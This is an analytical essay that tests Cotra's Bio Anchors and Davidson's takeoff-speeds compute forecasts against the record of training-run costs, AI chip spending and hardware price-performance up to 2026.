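Cotra's original forecast of compute was more accurate than her forecasts of spending or FLOP per dollar, because she overestimated spending and underestimated FLOP per dollar, and the errors offset each other. Her original path puts the largest run at 7 × 10^26 to 1 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026. A run costing $340 million would get about 5 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s and 8 × 10^26 on GB300s. Her 2022 revision corrected only the FLOP per dollar, so combining it with the $1 billion budget gives a forecast almost ten times too high.

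### How the tournament forecasts fared

The superforecasters' median forecast was that the largest training run would cost $35 million by the end of 2024. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had already cost slightly more, so their cost estimate was nearly right but almost two years late. Their growth rate was far too low. If the cost doubled every 8.4 years, it would rise from $35 million to about $300 million in 2050, but the record passed that amount by July 2026. Even the most aggressive inputs, $70 million in 2024 and a doubling every 6.7 years, imply only about $80 million by July 2026.

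In July 2026 the tournament's median forecast was about ten times too low, while Cotra's was 4 to 5 times too high. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so the forecasters couldn't account for the event that did most to raise budgets. Cotra had even less information in 2020, but she asked what companies could afford, which allowed for a change in their willingness to spend in a way that extrapolating from current projects didn't.

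The forecasters' median for FLOP per dollar in 2024 was 7 × 10^17, about half the central estimate for an H100. According to Hadshar, this was partly because the question asked about retail prices and many forecasters used an outdated Wikipedia table, so some predicted future prices worse than those already available. Their 4.1-year halving time was also too slow for the years since, though the fastest in their range, 2.6 years, was almost the same as Cotra's.

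With the superforecasters' median inputs, the chance in Cotra's model that someone could afford the compute for a transformative model by 2050 falls from about 46% to 20%, and the median date moves from around 2050 to around 2090. The difference in spending growth is the largest single cause of this shift. Cotra entered each of these inputs as a single number, so her final distribution leaves out the uncertainty in them, an objection also raised in the comment on her draft.

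### Was she close on both?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander asked why Cotra's model, with such good premises, arrived at a date that now looks about twenty years too late. Using figures from John Crox's 2025 report card, which compared Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data, he judged that Cotra was "pretty close" on willingness to spend and on FLOP per dollar. She did not account for training runs getting longer, and her large error was on algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual gain was about 200%.

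By his figures, physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold, or 10.7-fold together. Cotra's inputs give very different results before and after 2025.

| Growth per year | Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Alexander's figures for the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | ×5.3 | ×1.9 | ×3.6 |
| Algorithms | ×1.3 | ×1.3 | ×3.0 |
| Effective compute | ×6.9 | ×2.4 | ×10.7 |

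Between 2020 and 2025, Cotra expected more growth in physical compute than there was, so algorithms account for the whole shortfall in her forecast and Alexander's diagnosis holds. His diagnosis is weaker for the years after 2025. If growth continues at the recorded rates, algorithms explain 56% of the gap in log terms and physical compute the other 44%, because Cotra expected spending growth to slow and it hasn't yet. Nvidia's chip revenue roughly doubled in the year to October 2026, and Epoch AI finds compute spending growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

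Alexander also writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to improve 3.6-fold a year. Cotra's central values don't produce that number in either period, and it matches Alexander's figure for actual growth in physical compute.

He is right about the growth rate of price-performance, but the level in Cotra's 2020 draft was several times too low. He is right about spending to within a factor of about five, which is a small error in a model whose compute requirements span more than twenty orders of magnitude. His remark that the two forecasters "more or less predicted" the data-centre buildout goes too far in Cotra's case, because she did not forecast total purchases.

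Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress because she relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to 2 to 3 years or a little more, because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a transformative task. Even the unadjusted trend is only a 1.7-fold improvement a year. Alexander's explanation is that matching an old image classifier was an easy task with little room left for improvement, while frontier AI still had plenty.

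### Years of growth left before the ceiling

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* adopted Cotra's ceiling and put it at $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP in 2021. With 3% growth it stands at about $270 billion in 2026, still in 2021 dollars. The most expensive known run cost about $360 million in the same dollars, so the ceiling is about 750 times higher. The time left depends on how fast the cost of a run grows relative to the economy:

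years left = ln(750) / (ln(growth in cost) − ln(1.03))

| Growth in the cost of a run | Years from July 2026 | Ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|
| ×1.41 (Cotra's rate after 2025) | 21 | 2047 |
| ×2 (most expensive run since GPT-4) | 10 | 2036 |
| ×2.5 (leading models, if runs stop getting longer) | 7.5 | early 2034 |
| ×3.1 (machine-learning systems, 2009 to 2022) | 6 | 2032 |
| ×3.5 (leading models, recent trend) | 5.4 | late 2031 |

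The twofold rate best matches the quantity Cotra projected, because it follows the single most expensive run. At that rate, spending would reach the ceiling in about ten years, around 2036. On Cotra's own path, which starts from $1 billion in 2025, spending would reach it in about 2042 at the earliest, and later if growth slowed on the way. If an undisclosed run cost three times as much as the known record, the 2036 date would be less than two years earlier.

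Such dates have been unreliable in the past. In 2018 Ryan Carey extrapolated the much faster spending growth that researchers then believed in, and expected spending to reach 1% of US GDP within 3.5 to 10 years. The 3.5 years ended in 2022, when the largest training runs cost tens of millions of dollars.

A training run at the ceiling would also need hardware worth far more than the run's budget. If servers and networking lost 24% of their value a year, a nine-month run would use up 18% of their purchase price. The equipment would therefore have to be worth about $1.5 trillion, or more than 5% of a year's US GDP, though its owner could use it for other work before and after. The ceiling would be much closer if it applied to the cluster's purchase price. One percent of US GDP is roughly $330 billion in 2026 dollars, nine times the estimated cost of Colossus 2. If the cost of leading clusters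 kept growing 1.9-fold a year, that gap would close in under four years.

Total AI spending does not show when the limit binds. The five hyperscalers expect capital expenditure of around $800 billion in 2026, already more than 2% of US GDP, but that money pays for thousands of training runs, serving users and ordinary cloud computing.

Once spending on a single run reached the ceiling, it could grow only as fast as the economy. At Cotra's rates, the physical compute used in a run would then grow 1.36-fold a year, down from 1.87-fold, and better price-performance would account for 90% of that growth.

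## Davidson's spending and hardware assumptions against the record

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) uses Cotra's formula for training compute to estimate how long takeoff will last. He measures takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks people were paid for in 2020 to AI that could do all of them. According to the summary from Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Davidson worked, his best guess is that the second system needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, and his model's median time for that increase is three years.

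Davidson's forecast covers the world's supply of AI chips as well as the largest training run, so it is more directly comparable to the chip-sales record than Cotra's.

### Spending, the largest run and chip research

Davidson splits the budget of the largest training run in two:

spending on the largest run = world spending on AI compute × the largest run's share of it

Davidson expected chip production to limit world spending once companies and governments wanted as many chips as they could get, so he looked at how fast comparable industries had expanded. The chipmaker TSMC's revenue had grown 14% to 29% a year, and munitions output in the Second World War mostly 20% to 45%. If the number of chip factories doubles in the time it takes to build one, it grows 14% to 35% a year. Based on these figures, he settled on 22% a year and said he would be surprised by less than 10% or more than 40%.

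These are continuous growth rates, so 22% means growth by a factor of e^0.22, or about 1.25, a year. Davidson also simplified by treating "spending" as something like the number of chips, ignoring the possibility that buyers bid up prices.

The largest training run's share of world compute can grow much faster, because it started at about 0.01%. Davidson estimated that the world's discrete GPUs (those sold as separate chips) could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP a year running nonstop, and that the largest known run used about 2 × 10^24. He thought one run could realistically use 10% of that annual total, for instance by using 30% of the world's compute for four months.

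In Davidson's model, FLOP per dollar doubles *r* times each time cumulative spending on semiconductor research doubles. Davidson set *r* at 5.2 by dividing the annual growth in GPUs' FLOP per dollar between 2006 and 2022, 28%, by the annual growth in cumulative research spending, 5.4%. Other periods gave values from 4.3 to 7.1. With *r* at 5.2, each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes about 14% more research than the one before. The model also lowers *r* as chips approach physical limits.

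### The wake-up

Davidson assumed that investment would speed up when governments, large technology companies and militaries "wake up" to AI's economic and strategic value. He thought impressive demonstrations would probably be enough to cause this, well before AI produced trillions of dollars a year. Because the computer model needs a definite trigger, it starts the speed-up when AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks.

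The table gives his original rates, with the equivalent yearly growth factor in brackets.

| | Before wake-up | After wake-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI compute | about 20% (×1.22) | 22% (×1.25) | 10% of world output |
| Largest run's share of compute | 55% (×1.7) until 2030, then constant | 75% (×2.1) or 110% (×3.0) | 10% |
| Spending on hardware research | 4% to 5% (×1.05) | 17% (×1.19) | 3% of world output |
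| FLOP per dollar | about 25% (×1.28) | rising slowly towards 88% (×2.4) | physical limits |

The first two rates before wake-up follow from Davidson's projections that world compute spending will rise fivefold from 2022 to 2030 and spending on the largest run 400-fold. His summary gives a growth rate of 75% a year for the largest run's share after wake-up, but his argument for that figure leads to a tenfold rise every two years, or about 110% a year. The interactive version of the model uses 110%.

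With the 75% figure, spending on the largest run grows at a continuously compounded rate of 97% a year after wake-up, or 2.6-fold annually. Once the run reaches its maximum share, its spending can grow only as fast as world spending. Before then, adding 25% for hardware and 31% for algorithms brings the total to 153% a year, so a 10,000-fold increase would take about six years. The model's median time is only half as long because AI takes over part of the research.

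### Chip spending and world output

World spending on AI chips has grown much faster than Davidson assumed for either phase. After inflation, it grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 1.6-fold in 2025, and spending on Nvidia's chips roughly doubled in the year to October 2026. Growth in even the slowest of these years exceeded the 40% (×1.49) that would have surprised him.

The next table uses world output of roughly $105 trillion in 2023, $110 trillion in 2024 and $115 trillion in 2025. For 2022, it uses Davidson's estimate of the AI chip market and his round figure of $100 trillion for world output.

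| | Spending on AI chips (billion nominal dollars) | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 0.02% |
| 2023 | 37 | 0.035% |
| 2024 | 117 | 0.11% |
| 2025 | 196 | 0.17% |

Chip sales data suggest a lower figure for 2022, around $12 billion, which would make the rise steeper. The fivefold increase Davidson projected by 2030 had already happened by 2024, though his projection covered all discrete GPUs, including those not used for AI.

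The share of world output spent on compute would have to rise another 60-fold to reach Davidson's ceiling of 10%. That would take about nine years at the 2025 pace, or about 21 at the pace he assumes after "wake-up". Chips are about half the cost of an AI data centre, so the ceiling is closer if "spending on compute" includes the servers, buildings and power equipment.

One main reason Davidson's forecast missed is that AI chips were a small part of a semiconductor industry with $550 billion of revenue, so their production could grow by taking factory capacity from other products. Davidson noticed this effect in the AI chip market's growth of about 30% a year, but did not expect it to last after wake-up. The effect has a limit, since AI chip sales in 2025 already equaled more than a third of the whole industry's 2022 revenue.

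The other reason is that higher prices per chip added to the rise in spending. Davidson's rate is closer to a forecast of the number of chips than of dollars, and the number of chips Nvidia and Google sold in 2025 grew about 1.3-fold, almost exactly his central rate. But the number of Nvidia dies, a better measure of factory output, roughly doubled, so he still underestimated how fast AI chip production could grow.

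### The largest run's share

Davidson's projection for the cost of the largest training run was much more accurate. He started from about $10 million for PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, and expected about $4 billion in 2030. At a steady growth rate, the largest run would cost about $200 million in mid-2026. The most expensive known run by then had cost roughly $400 million, and the record cost had been growing about twofold a year, compared with the 2.1-fold growth he projected.

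But Davidson was right about the total for the wrong reason. In his model, the training run grows mainly by taking a larger share of the world's compute, and that share has hardly changed. GPT-4, trained in 2022, took roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's series for Nvidia's installed chips implies a capacity of about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP a year at the end of 2022, which is close to Davidson's figure, so GPT-4 used about 0.1% of a year's capacity. In 2026, a run costing as much as the most expensive known one would get 5 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^26 FLOP. That is again about 0.1% of a year's capacity, since the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 could do about 6 × 10^29 FLOP a year.

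An undisclosed run several times as large would raise the recent figure, but only a far larger one would match Davidson's model. At 55% a year, the share would have grown about ninefold between 2022 and 2026.

A run could therefore still grow about 100-fold before it reached Davidson's maximum share. He had estimated the remaining room at 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold in 2022 and expected it to shrink to between 10-fold and 100-fold by 2030. His 2022 estimate was too high partly because GPT-4 was not yet public. A developer would need access to several companies' data centres to achieve the remaining 100-fold growth quickly. Thirty percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 is about 6 million H100e, four times the size of Colossus 2.

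In Davidson's model, spending accounts for 47% of the growth in the world's compute just after wake-up, when world spending grows 22% a year and FLOP per dollar grows 25%. Spending's share falls to about 20% once research pushes growth in FLOP per dollar to 88% a year. The actual share from 2023 to 2025 was 65%.

### Whether the surge was the wake-up

The surge came about a decade earlier than Davidson's model projected. The model put wake-up around 2034, a date that Astral Codex Ten called "way too conservative" in 2023.

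Spending also rose without AI reaching the model's trigger, the automation of 6% of cognitive tasks. Davidson valued automating 1% of these tasks at about $500 billion a year, which makes 6% worth about $3 trillion. In 2023 he put AI's economic impact at under $100 billion a year. Buyers were acting on what they expected AI to become. Davidson had said they might do this after impressive demonstrations, but the model's automation threshold did not account for it.

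The years since 2023 resemble Davidson's wake-up phase in some respects. Spending on chips sped up abruptly after two flat quarters in 2022, and by 2026 Nvidia was describing demand far above supply, the condition under which Davidson thought production would limit growth. The five hyperscalers plan around $800 billion of capex for 2026, which is approaching the trillions of dollars a year that he expected investment to reach.

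Other parts of the phase have not happened. The largest run has not taken a rapidly growing share of compute, and FLOP per dollar has grown 1.40-fold to 1.49-fold a year, far below the 2.4-fold a year eventually reached in the model.

The pattern fits an early, partial wake-up, in which total spending jumped but the model's other changes had not yet followed. If so, the model's dates for later events are probably too late, because more chips arrive sooner than it assumes. But starting the model's post-wake-up growth rates in 2023 and changing nothing else would give too little growth in total chip spending and too much in the largest run's share. An early surge would also not necessarily mean a faster takeoff. Davidson pointed out that scaling up training before AI becomes very capable leaves less room to scale suddenly afterwards.

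### How much of the hardware gain came from the boom

The model's link between research and price-performance makes it possible to ask whether the spending boom caused the recent gains. The answer depends on how much the boom adds to the existing stock of research. In the model,

growth of FLOP per dollar = *r* × (this year's research ÷ all research to date)

If cumulative research is growing 5.5% a year, the total is about 18 times a single year's budget, so a larger budget takes many years to change the total much. Davidson warned that FLOP per dollar would take more than ten years to start growing at the new, faster rate.

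If growth in research budgets had risen from 5% to 17% a year at the start of 2023, the annual improvement in FLOP per dollar would be 1.33-fold at first, 1.48-fold after three years and 1.9-fold after ten. At the end of 2025, FLOP per dollar would be only about 18% higher than without the faster budget growth. The model includes a one-year delay before a new design enters production, which cuts the gain to about 7%.

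The average dollar spent on chips in 2025 bought 2.35 times as much computing power as in 2023. Extra research would therefore explain at most about a fifth of that improvement, measured in logs. Most of the rest is growth the model would have predicted without a boom, and some comes from factors the model leaves out, such as buyers switching to better chips and Blackwell's unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic.

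Research budgets give a rough check on the model. For it to account for the whole 2.35-fold gain, cumulative research would have had to rise about 18% in two years. Davidson puts semiconductor research at about $80 billion in 2022, so spending would have had to be about $130 billion a year, some $44 billion above trend. Nvidia spent about $4 billion on research in 2021, and quadrupling that would have covered only about a quarter of the $44 billion. In the years before the boom, the research budgets of Nvidia and ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, grew 17% to 19% a year, while TSMC's grew only 4% to 5%.

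The conclusion could change if only research aimed at AI chips is relevant, which Davidson put at perhaps a few billion dollars a year. He thought this research probably mattered more over short periods, when designers adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI. It had been growing much faster than the broader category, judging by the growth in Nvidia's research of 14% a year since 2005 and 19% since 2016, so *r* would have to be about 2 to 3 instead of 5.2 to match the record.

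Under either definition, doubling the yearly research budget doubles the growth rate of FLOP per dollar. Doubling all semiconductor research costs another $80 billion a year, while doubling AI chip research costs a few billion, which Nvidia could easily pay from its data-centre revenue. Under the narrower definition, the boom could therefore have sped up chip design quickly. But the GB200 was selling in volume by late 2024, so much of its design work probably predates the largest increases in revenue. Rubin and its successors are a better test of the argument under the narrower definition.

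### The 2025 update

Early in 2025 a forecaster updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's trends. The effective compute of the largest training run was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model. Spending on training was rising about 2.5-fold a year and hardware was becoming 35% to 60% more cost-effective each year, which together gave roughly 4- to 5-fold annual growth in physical compute. Algorithms were improving about 3-fold a year.

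The forecaster also lowered the assumed effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, judging that AI systems in late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The two changes had these effects on the model.

| Change | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
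| Both | late 2028 |

The forecaster then added a gradual slowdown in growth and compared several scenarios. Their dates ranged from 2026 to 2035, with a central case of 2027 to 2028 and a mean of about 2030.

Faster growth in effective compute moved the date by five to six years on its own, but by only three to four years when added to the lower requirement. It therefore accounts for a third to a half of the shift.

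Most of this part came from algorithms. The original 2.5-fold figure appears to include only spending (about 2-fold) and algorithms (about 1.25-fold). Including Davidson's 1.28-fold hardware gain raises it to about 3.2-fold. In log terms, algorithms account for about two thirds of the difference between 3.2-fold and 12-fold growth, and physical compute accounts for the other third. Physical compute would then explain only one to two years of a shift of more than a decade. This is approximate because dates in the model don't move in proportion to growth rates.

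The update attributed the faster spending growth to a rise in the largest run's share of compute. It left world spending unchanged because the AI boom had not yet meaningfully raised semiconductor production. That was defensible for total chip output, but the growth has since come from spending on AI chips instead. The choice matters because the share can rise only to 10%. A model that relies on it will predict a slowdown once the share has grown 100-fold, while world spending could keep growing for years after that.

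However, the growth of chip production seems to have little effect on the speed of takeoff. Raising the growth rate after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year relative to world output shortened takeoff by only about four months in the central scenario.

The update's budget assumption already looks too low. In its central scenario, developers train leading models in 2027 in data centres that cost about $10 billion to build. At 2025 prices, the servers and networking in Colossus 2 alone would have cost about $35 billion by November 2026.

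### How robust the model is

A reviewer Davidson consulted wrote in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that Davidson's report was close to the best this kind of analysis could do. But the reviewer thought many of its equations could be "completely off", and objected that Davidson had not tested the model against the past. The reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 and checking how well it predicted the next ten years, although Davidson had partly fitted the parameters to those years.

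The record since 2022 tests Davidson's model on data he could not have fitted it to, though it covers the model's inputs better than its conclusions. His projected cost for the largest training run was about right, hardware improved somewhat faster than he assumed, and his projection of total chip spending was far off.

A more specific criticism concerns the date of wake-up. The model doesn't estimate separately how much compute AI needs to automate 5%, 20% or 100% of tasks. It calculates the first two from the requirement for full automation, *T*, and the ratio between the requirements for 100% and 20%, *G*:

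compute for 20% = *T* / *G*

compute for 5% = *T* / *G*^(9.5/7)

Suppose full automation needs 1,000 times as much compute, while the requirement for 20% automation stays the same. Both *T* and *G* rise 1,000-fold, and the requirement for 5% automation falls about 12-fold. Making the hardest tasks harder therefore brings wake-up forward by about two and a half years. One critic rewrote this part of the code so that the early requirements no longer depended on the gap between 20% and 100%, and the wake-up date no longer changed.

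Davidson answered that the link is reasonable because if tasks are bunched closely together in difficulty above 20%, they are probably bunched more closely below it too. That is a fair argument for some relationship between the two, but not for this exact formula, which determines when the model's investors start to spend more.

The same critic argued that Davidson's parameters may be correlated in reality. For example, bottlenecks that slow takeoff might also delay full automation, even though the model lets a user change one and hold the other fixed. The simulations draw parameters from wide ranges, which shows how much the results depend on those values but not whether the equations connecting them are right.

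Davidson has defended using cumulative research to predict progress as the best method he knows, and for that reason gave the returns to research a wide range in his simulations. He has conceded that the model does not represent companies' incentives to invest. Instead, investment speeds up once AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Companies have spent heavily on AI since 2023 because they expect profits, long before AI reached that threshold, so this omission has probably caused more error in the model than any single growth rate.

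A later model, *GATE* (2025), keeps the link between research and better hardware but adds adjustment costs that make it more expensive to expand compute capacity quickly. Users can change the size of these costs. They could then compare a surge like the one since 2023 with the cost of building capacity that quickly, instead of with a growth rate that Davidson had to guess from wartime munitions and TSMC's revenue.
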